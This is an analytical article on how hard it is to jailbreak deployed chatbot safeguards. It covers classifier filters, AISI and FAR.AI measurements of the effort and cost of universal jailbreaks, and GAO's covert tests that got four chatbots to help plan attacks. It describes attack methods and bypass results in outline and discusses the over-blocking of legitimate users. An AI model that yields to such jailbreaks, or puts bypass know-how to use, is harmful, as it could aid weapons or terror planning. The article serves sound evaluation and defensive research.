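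The researchers used a large amount of computing power to test whether each defence could fail, and did not try to measure how much effort breaking it required, so their results do not show that every guardrail is equally easy to break. Their experiments, like the theorems, mostly dealt with defences one at a time. They still consider filters worth having because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

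### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a more serious attempt at a filter. The developers start with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. The permitted subjects include high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and the forbidden ones include how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of example requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples and combine them with known jailbreak methods, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a forbidden subject in many forms. The developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier updates its score as the chatbot writes and cuts the answer off if the score gets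 too high. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with human attackers. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak (one method that worked on all ten questions). The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

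One report briefly seemed to have succeeded because a programming error let the chatbot continue for up to 128 tokens, or fragments of words, after the classifier had signalled it to stop. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, which was in the surrounding software.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version to block chemical weapons content and tested it with automatically generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time when the classifiers were added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

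These are good results, but they come from two different systems. One withstood thousands of hours of human attack but blocked nearly half of all traffic. The other was practical to use but was tested only with automated tests. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions a universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty, although Sharma and colleagues had reported none.

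The focus on universal jailbreaks is based on the same idea as OpenAI's hypothesis that a weapon-maker needs help over many steps. If he needs ten detailed answers and has a 60% chance of getting each, his chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation but stress that it is only an illustration. It assumes that success on one question is independent of success on the others, which is doubtful because a method that works on one question will often work on related ones.

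### A cheaper successor

Further tests showed that the classifiers could miss answers that were harmful only given the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which judges each part of the answer together with the preceding conversation. This worked better but used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

To save money, the researchers added a first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes while writing, so it adds almost no cost. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model.

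Cunningham and colleagues asked people to try to jailbreak each version into answering eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
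| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

The improvement in security is less certain. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious jailbreak, and nobody got the chatbot to answer all eight questions. But at the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. If the attempts were independent, a system no more secure than the earlier one would still have had one or none about 12% of the time. The results are also hard to compare because the versions protected different chatbots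 and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties.

Anthropic presents the fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as an 87% drop. The drop is smaller when measured against the table's figure for the earlier design, which flagged only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues ran it. Both intermediate versions also flagged less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is very low for a filter that almost entirely withstood hundreds of hours of attacks.

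### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would block 990 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

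The filter stops 990 malicious conversations and lets ten through. It also blocks 0.1% of the nearly 100 million legitimate ones, or about 100,000. So only about 1% of its roughly 101,000 blocks are correct.

Catching more of the malicious conversations would barely change that percentage. Even if the filter caught all 1,000, about 99% of its blocks would still be mistakes. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more. At 0.01%, the filter would wrongly block about 10,000 conversations, and about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

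A company that banned everyone whose conversation the filter blocked would therefore ban mostly innocent people. It can instead check the blocked conversations again. Suppose a second classifier clears 99% of the innocent conversations flagged by the first and confirms 99% of the malicious ones. About 1,000 wrongful blocks and 980 correct ones remain, so roughly half are correct, but 20 malicious conversations get through instead of ten.

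This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Similar classifiers tend to be wrong about the same conversations, so adding a second one helps little. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a separate classifier worked well.

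Cunningham and colleagues define Anthropic's 0.05% figure as the share of all queries that the system flagged, while Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are almost equal if malicious queries are as rare as in the example, because nearly everything the filter flags is then harmless.

Missing a conversation about biological weapons could do far more harm than missing one about password theft, so a developer worried about those weapons has a reason to accept far more than 100,000 wrongful blocks.

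### Blocking more on purpose

Anthropic made that choice in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model it judged capable of giving significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and expected many false positives. The year before, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, CyberScoop quoted the company as saying that it had cut its weapons filters' false positives tenfold since it first described the filters.

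When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model normally answers instead. If the classifier wrongly blocks a request, the user therefore gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none, which makes a broad filter easier to tolerate.

Outside testers still noticed the difference. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collected their measurements from the model's first weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, it was about 35%. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 answered 93% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly when the weaker model could step in, and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

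In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

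Some of the remaining blocks are deliberate. In July Anthropic described a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through, a margin it had made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still warns of frequent switching in routine cybersecurity work and advises professional biologists against using the model. A false-positive rate therefore reflects both how well a classifier distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones and how cautious its owner wants to be.

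### When nobody finds a way through

A successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but a failed search for one proves much less. Nasr and colleagues therefore think that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The thousands of hours spent trying to break Anthropic's classifiers are good evidence that a casual attacker will not find a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, but weaker evidence about attackers with more skill, better tools or more to gain.

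Cunningham and colleagues report that the paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in the table, but that experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Government testers from the US and UK produced one universal jailbreak with an automated system, and Anthropic used that jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

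Developers can often repair a known weakness this way, but the repair may block legitimate users more often. Fable 5 went offline on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would return on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to stop a reported bypass. Search Engine Journal noted the company's warning that the classifier might flag harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In June, Fortune had quoted a spokesperson saying that users might see more false positives as Anthropic adapted its classifiers to new threats.

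9to5Google reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment is encouraging because they attack such systems professionally, but it is hard to compare with other results without knowing how long they tried to break the safeguards and how often they succeeded.

Failed attacks, however many, cannot show that every attack would fail, because there are far too many possible prompts to try and people keep inventing new methods. A test can show that a defence withstood particular attackers and tools for a certain number of hours, while blocking a certain share of legitimate requests. If the developer loosens the threshold or changes the model, the result no longer fully applies, and someone has to test the new version.

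## How much effort it takes experts to break deployed safeguards

The export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 followed a dispute about a jailbreak. According to F5 (2026), a security company, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that every deployed model has weaknesses of this kind, and that one such weakness was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. If every deployed model can be called "broken", the word doesn't distinguish a system that anyone can jailbreak with a prompt copied from a forum from one that takes an expert a week to jailbreak.

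Researchers try to measure how much time or money an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. Someone acting on impulse may give up after ten minutes, while a government or a terrorist group can pay an expert to work for months. A guardrail that takes seven hours to break will stop many more people than one that takes ten minutes, even though a determined attacker can break both.

Finding a jailbreak usually takes far more effort than using one. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort until the company blocks it, so these measurements describe the first attacker's effort.

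### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its tests. With AI companies' cooperation, AISI's experts test safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to get answers the companies forbid. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

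The effort rose sharply, however. In two tests of biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak on one leading model, but more than seven hours to invent a new one for another model released six months later. AISI describes the difference as roughly fortyfold.

That figure comes from a single pair of unnamed models, possibly from different developers. The ten minutes also exclude the time someone spent discovering the public jailbreak, while the seven hours include the time spent inventing a new one. So the later model may not be forty times harder to break from scratch. It is still a real improvement, because the public jailbreak no longer worked and most people who want to misuse a chatbot can't invent a new one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

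Seven hours is not much for a serious attacker. At a hypothetical expert rate of $200 an hour, the jailbreak would cost about $1,400.

UK AISI has not yet published a second edition, so there is no matching figure for 2026 models. The automated technique it announced in February affects how to interpret the earlier figure. If a program can do the searching, expert hours matter less, and the attacker pays for computing and access to the model.

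### Strong protection for biology, weak protection elsewhere

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to the work companies put into guarding against a narrow set of requests. The model's general intelligence can't explain it, because the model was the same in both cases.

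This helps explain why reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict each other. A company can truthfully say that its new model has strong safeguards against helping with biological weapons on the same day that users post screenshots of the model producing toxic text.

Some of the difference may come from the subject matter, since AISI suggests that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend. Safeguards are also uneven within categories, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

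The effort varies about as much between developers as between categories. Davies said that some of the latest models took around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found a similarly wide spread among 15 models from several companies. The success rate of attacks over several messages ranged from about 8% to 88%, depending on the model. Even strong models did worse in these longer conversations. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from about 2% with a single message to 11%, and for GPT-5.4 from about 3% to 25%. Cisco sells security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but that wouldn't explain why it found so many more in some models than in others.

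### Models that anyone can download

Guardrails are weakest on open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computer because the developer publishes the model's parameters. Users can cheaply train the model to stop refusing and can switch off any separate classifier. The developer cannot ban them or repair copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's experts broke these models much faster than they broke well-defended closed ones.

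One remaining option is to filter the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that filtering removed dangerous abilities from open-weight models of proteins while mostly sparing useful ones. Further training might bring the dangerous abilities back.

Open-weight models also limit what the guardrails on closed models can achieve. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker who can't get past a company's filters can therefore wait about half a year and download a comparable model with guardrails that are easy to remove.

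Those months still have some value, because governments and companies can use them to prepare for an ability before it becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, they could use the best models to find and fix flaws before criminals have models equally good at finding them.

### Do more capable models resist better?

Davies recalled that when he entered the field, people thought smarter models might understand when someone was trying to misuse them. AISI tested this idea by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

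R² measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another, on a scale from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (perfectly). A value of 0.097 means that differences in models' science scores account for about 10% of the variation in their resistance. The rest comes from safety training, other differences between the models and chance. The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, which fits Davies's remark that more capable models tend to be a bit more robust.

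There are few leading models to test, so the number of data points is probably small. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.15 to 0.66, and with ten it would be wider. At the top of the 20-model range, capability would account for about 44% of the variation. The result is good evidence that capability alone doesn't make a model safe, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit from capability.

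Cisco's tests give some reason to suspect that greater capability can help a model resist attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast has an optional reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. With this mode on, the success rate of attacks over several messages was about 45 percentage points lower. Reasoning tends to make models more capable, and it may also help them recognise an attack.

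AISI also notes that a more capable model can make a system easier to attack if it can decode messages that a weaker filter can't.

### The same attacks on four models

AISI does not name the models in its comparisons, so customers cannot use the comparisons to choose a safer product. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, names the models it tests. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, it ran the same attacks in July 2026 on the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

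The researchers collected 67 jailbreak methods, mostly adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations of these methods at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried the combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so FAR.AI tested attacks in stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these moved on to 24 new requests, and those that passed this second round were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more domains.

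| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated) |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those chosen by the expert. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains. But the expert found no attack that worked reliably on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

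The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, including the two that did badly in other domains. This fits AISI's finding that companies have protected biology best, as do FAR.AI's results for an older model, Grok 4.3. The expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better, and sometimes worse, in the other four domains.

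The biology result may look better than it should, because FAR.AI's automated judge was least reliable in biology. If the judge missed a third of every attack's successes, even a perfect attack would score only 48 out of 72, below the 54 needed to count as universal. It can't have missed that many every time, because it recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, but it could have missed other universal jailbreaks.

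FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, though FAR.AI cites newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

### What $58 and $14,000 mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Since an attacker needs only one, FAR.AI also estimated the cost of testing attacks one at a time until one proved reliable. Leaving out biology, this was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Testing each candidate in full, without a cheap first check, would raise the cost to about $700 to $950 for Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the dollar amounts depend heavily on the method.

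These figures all apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker who had to build the tools would need more effort, and one who found a working jailbreak on a forum would need less.

In the full results of FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain.

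The $14,000 is an estimated minimum, not the cost of a jailbreak that someone found. If three in every 1,000 possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random search of 1,000 would find at least one about 95% of the time. FAR.AI found none, so it assumed that universal jailbreaks are rarer than that and calculated the least an attacker would expect to spend on finding one. The estimate depends mainly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, so a longer unsuccessful search would have given a higher figure for the same models.

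The estimate also covers only the kinds of attack that FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers because they were too expensive to run at this scale, but it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the strongest models. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against fixed attacks. FAR.AI's results are therefore much better evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weak than that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were strong.

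FAR.AI had previously worked with two of the companies it ranked. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how it helped OpenAI improve GPT-5's safeguards and reported problems that both OpenAI and Google fixed. Gemini still did poorly in the ranking despite FAR.AI's tie to Google.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which sets out what FAR.AI thinks every leading model should withstand. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed jailbreak methods can reliably get it to give practical help with the five kinds of harm.

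For the standard, FAR.AI chose only attacks that known defences can stop, and several developers already use those defences in their products. Its recommendations include checking the user's request, the model's reasoning and the final answer separately, so that one check can catch what another misses.

A model that fails FAR.AI's standard lacks protection that competitors have shown to be practical, though FAR.AI doesn't claim that a model that passes is secure. The standard can therefore help a government decide which models to buy, or help a regulator that can't test everything decide what to examine first.

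The ranking's main weakness is that it doesn't account for over-blocking. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in July, before Anthropic loosened the very broad biology filter it had launched the model with. Some of the model's resistance, at least in biology, may therefore have come from blocking legitimate users too. To make the ranking fairer, testers could also send each model harmless requests from chemists and security engineers and count the refusals.

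FAR.AI plans to test major new models as they appear and to make the standard stricter over time. The July ranking does not cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

### Does protection follow investment?

FAR.AI concludes from its results that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". AISI similarly holds that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies put into them. If this is right, many of the failures people cite as proof that guardrails can't work reflect companies' choices.

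The best evidence for this view is the variation within a single model. When a model takes five hours to break in one category and ten minutes in another, its developer has clearly managed to build a much stronger guardrail than it uses elsewhere. The comparison between companies also supports this view. Google could surely afford better protection than Gemini 3.1 Pro had, and the defences that FAR.AI recommends are public.

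FAR.AI attributes the strongest results, those of Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing, counted in Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an illustrative dollar an hour, that would cost about fifty times FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate. FAR.AI's search found nothing that OpenAI had missed, which isn't surprising given how much smaller it was.

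The evidence is inconclusive because nobody outside the companies knows how much each one spends on safeguards. AISI measured capability and resistance but not spending, and a weak link between the first two doesn't show that spending explains the remaining differences in resistance. Some categories may also be easier to protect than others for the same money.

Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has spent a decade working to make AI systems resist attack. Until recently, he was fairly pessimistic about whether effective defences against misuse were possible, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

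But investment has so far only made attacks take more effort, which is the third meaning of "achievable". There is no sign that it can achieve the first, in which forbidden outputs never appear. AISI has broken every system it tested, including those with the best protection. After its work on GPT-5, FAR.AI wrote that there were "still no technical solutions to many of the problems" it finds. That is compatible with its later slogan only if the slogan is about easy, well-known attacks. Companies can choose to stop those, but nobody has shown that they can stop every attack by a skilled and patient expert.

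### Cheaper attacks and the weakest model

Attacks can also come to take less effort. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 with a random search, which required no skill at choosing attacks. Someone had to build the tools first, but they can be reused on the next model. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it".

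Automation helps defenders too. OpenAI used the jailbreaks from its automatic search to improve GPT-5.6's classifiers. A company that runs its own model can fix a weakness for all users at once, and attackers who relied on it then have to find another. But an attacker needs only one weakness that the company has missed. AISI's and FAR.AI's figures don't show which side gains more from automation over time.

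An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If several models are capable enough for the task, the attacker needs to break only the one that is cheapest to break. In FAR.AI's tests, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons cost an estimated $102 on Grok 4.5. Raising the cost on Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $1 million would not stop an attacker for whom Grok was good enough. Stronger safeguards still prevent harm if the models they protect are more capable than the alternatives, or if some attackers don't try other models. But one company's investment can't protect the public by itself, which is a reason to want a minimum standard for all companies.

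FAR.AI chose its five domains partly because they include biological weapons and cyberattacks, the dangers developers have worked hardest to guard against. It expects models that fail there to be weak in other areas too. Its leaderboard and AISI's fortyfold comparison don't cover chatbots that encourage suicide or make sexual images of real people, so they don't measure how hard it is to get those outputs or whether a user would need a jailbreak.

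## Covert tests of public chatbots

AISI's experts attack models with the companies' cooperation. Other testers open ordinary accounts, pose as customers, and tell the company afterwards or not at all. GAO, the congressional auditor, did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots gave GAO's investigators information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack.

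### Testing without telling the company

A company that expects a test could treat the testers' accounts differently, for example by watching them more closely or exempting them from bans so that the testers can keep working. Covert testers get the same model, filters and account monitoring as any other customer, and also learn whether the company notices them.

A few covert accounts can't represent every customer's experience. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, said it moderates some accounts more strictly than others. SpaceXAI considers paid US accounts, the kind GAO used, a lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO might have faced stricter checks with a free account, but terrorists can also pay for subscriptions.

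The main drawback of covert testing is that testers see only what a customer sees. Two platforms removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or a software error was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Someone with access to the companies' records could probably have determined the cause.

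Testers who cooperate with a company can also examine its products more closely. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

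Cooperation also lets a company fix faults sooner. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounts that GAO ran its tests in the spring, but Anthropic was still asking in an October letter for enough detail to reproduce the results.

The results of cooperative tests, however, aren't always published. In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems at an event run by NIST with company representatives present. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but NIST never published the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who said that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. GAO published its findings but withheld its prompts and methods so that nobody could copy them, which means outside researchers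 can't repeat its tests.

### Four tests in two scenarios

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI systems. GAO dated its report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November. By then Hassan was preparing to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, and she promised early hearings on AI safety.

GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick the four platforms. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It tested each platform once and did not reveal which platform gave which answers. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions, all consumer models of that spring, as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

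Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each platform produced usable information in less than 12 hours.

One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, which was too late to keep the information from him. Against a real attacker, the suspension might still have helped if the company had also warned the police, because the attacker would have had to gather materials and carry out the plan.

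GAO notes that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience. The 12 hours cover the planning as well as the jailbreak, so they are not comparable with the seven hours an AISI expert needed to invent a jailbreak for biological misuse.

### How GAO judged the plans

GAO called the plans "largely viable" based on its investigators' own research, site visits and consultations with experts. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that one of the devices would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). For safety, the investigators modified some checks and left some instructions untested.

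They also found mistakes. One plan's map had roads in the wrong places, and another plan did not account for walls that would have got in the way, according to the Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), carried by WFTV. IBTimes UK adds that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event.

Walsh told Cybernews that the plans for the grid had "some hiccups" but that the bomb plans were completely "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. The claim about the bomb plans seems too strong. Only the two bombing plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh may have been thinking only of the instructions for the device.

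The difference matters because anyone can check the date of a public event, but a beginner might not notice an error in technical instructions that could ruin the attack. The most worrying of GAO's findings is that its experts checked some of those instructions and found them sound.

The investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience (MeriTalk, 2026), so the results don't show that a beginner could have produced the same plans. GAO tested whether the chatbots gave information that could help someone plan an attack, and it acknowledged that the success of a real attack would also depend on other circumstances.

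### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. It also objected to the study's design.

One criticism was that GAO had run too few tests. GAO agreed that its results described a single point in time, were too few to be statistically significant, and could not be used to compare platforms.

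With a 5% cutoff, GAO's single success on each platform can't rule out that as few as 5% of such attempts would work there. Even if the success rate was the same on all four platforms, it could have been as low as 47%, with about half of attempts failing, because four attempts would then all succeed about 5% of the time.

But in each attempt, people worked for hours and could change their approach whenever the chatbot refused. An attacker who fails can try again another day, so a chatbot that complies half the time is not much harder for a persistent attacker to misuse than one that always complies.

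Anthropic's other main objection was that GAO had no baseline and had not measured uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with other means, such as a search engine. GAO conceded that the details were "not novel" and that many were available online. But it also wrote that the chatbots had taken hours to complete plans that could otherwise have taken weeks or months, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

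GAO's figure of "weeks or months" is an estimate, because it did not time anyone making the same plans without a chatbot. In its answer to Anthropic, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Some saving is plausible, since a chatbot can collect scattered facts and fit them to a particular place. GAO also thought that the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research would miss.

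The missing baseline seriously weakens any claim that chatbots make attacks more likely, but it matters much less to the claim that the guardrails failed. Google's policy, for example, forbids outputs that enable dangerous activities, even if a user could have found the same facts with a search engine. The chatbots first refused some requests and later gave the investigators what they wanted, which is a failure by the companies' own standards.

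### OpenAI's count and its replay

OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to the description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That reply counters the claim that ChatGPT's safeguards held, but doesn't establish how much of the plan came from ChatGPT. An independent expert would need the full conversations to determine that.

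Walsh said representatives of one company, which he did not name, had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told him that roughly a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something safer. Taken literally, those figures would mean that no prompt got a harmful answer, but GAO did get the information it sought.

OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. That percentage is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who builds a plan in steps. Many of the answers he needs may be harmless by themselves, and a few bad ones may supply the rest, even if the chatbot refuses hundreds of other requests in the same conversation.

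OpenAI also sent the prompts behind those 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. It refused the prompts that had led to the three substandard responses. GAO did not verify OpenAI's test.

The replay is evidence that Astra handles those requests better, but weaker evidence that GAO would have failed against Astra. The replayed messages were tailored to an older model's answers. If Astra had refused, the investigators would have tried something else, as Nasr and colleagues did with defences that had passed tests against fixed attacks.

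Google likewise replied that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI said it had since improved every layer of its technology, including the training that makes Grok refuse requests with hidden criminal intent. These claims may well be true, and the report, which describes spring 2026, was already out of date when GAO released it. But newer models are not always more resistant. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on 17 November, the day before GAO's report, that it had adjusted the new models' refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this line in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thinks the adjustment only partly solved the problem.

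### "Not fully in the control"

In a video interview GAO released with the report, Walsh said the results showed that the chatbots are "not fully in the control" of the companies that run them, FedScoop reports. This could mean that the companies can't reliably make them refuse, or that the chatbots act on aims of their own.

GAO's results support the first meaning, since all four chatbots helped with attacks even though their companies forbid it. But the companies do have some control. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, so a company can shut down a whole subject if it accepts the loss of legitimate uses. The companies lack a precise way to refuse attackers while still helping engineers and chemists. Their lack of control is therefore partly technical and partly the result of a reasonable wish to sell a useful product.

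The four tests don't support the second meaning, because they don't show how close any system is to acting against people by itself. In each one, a deceptive user asked for something and the chatbot eventually supplied it, which is misuse. Walsh seems to agree, because he told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us". He was less careful in the GAO interview, where he compared current systems with Skynet, the machine that attacks humanity in *The Terminator*, and placed them "a step before that".

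Walsh also said that the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question. That is plausible when users hide their motive, as GAO's investigators did, but less so when they give it away.

### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old

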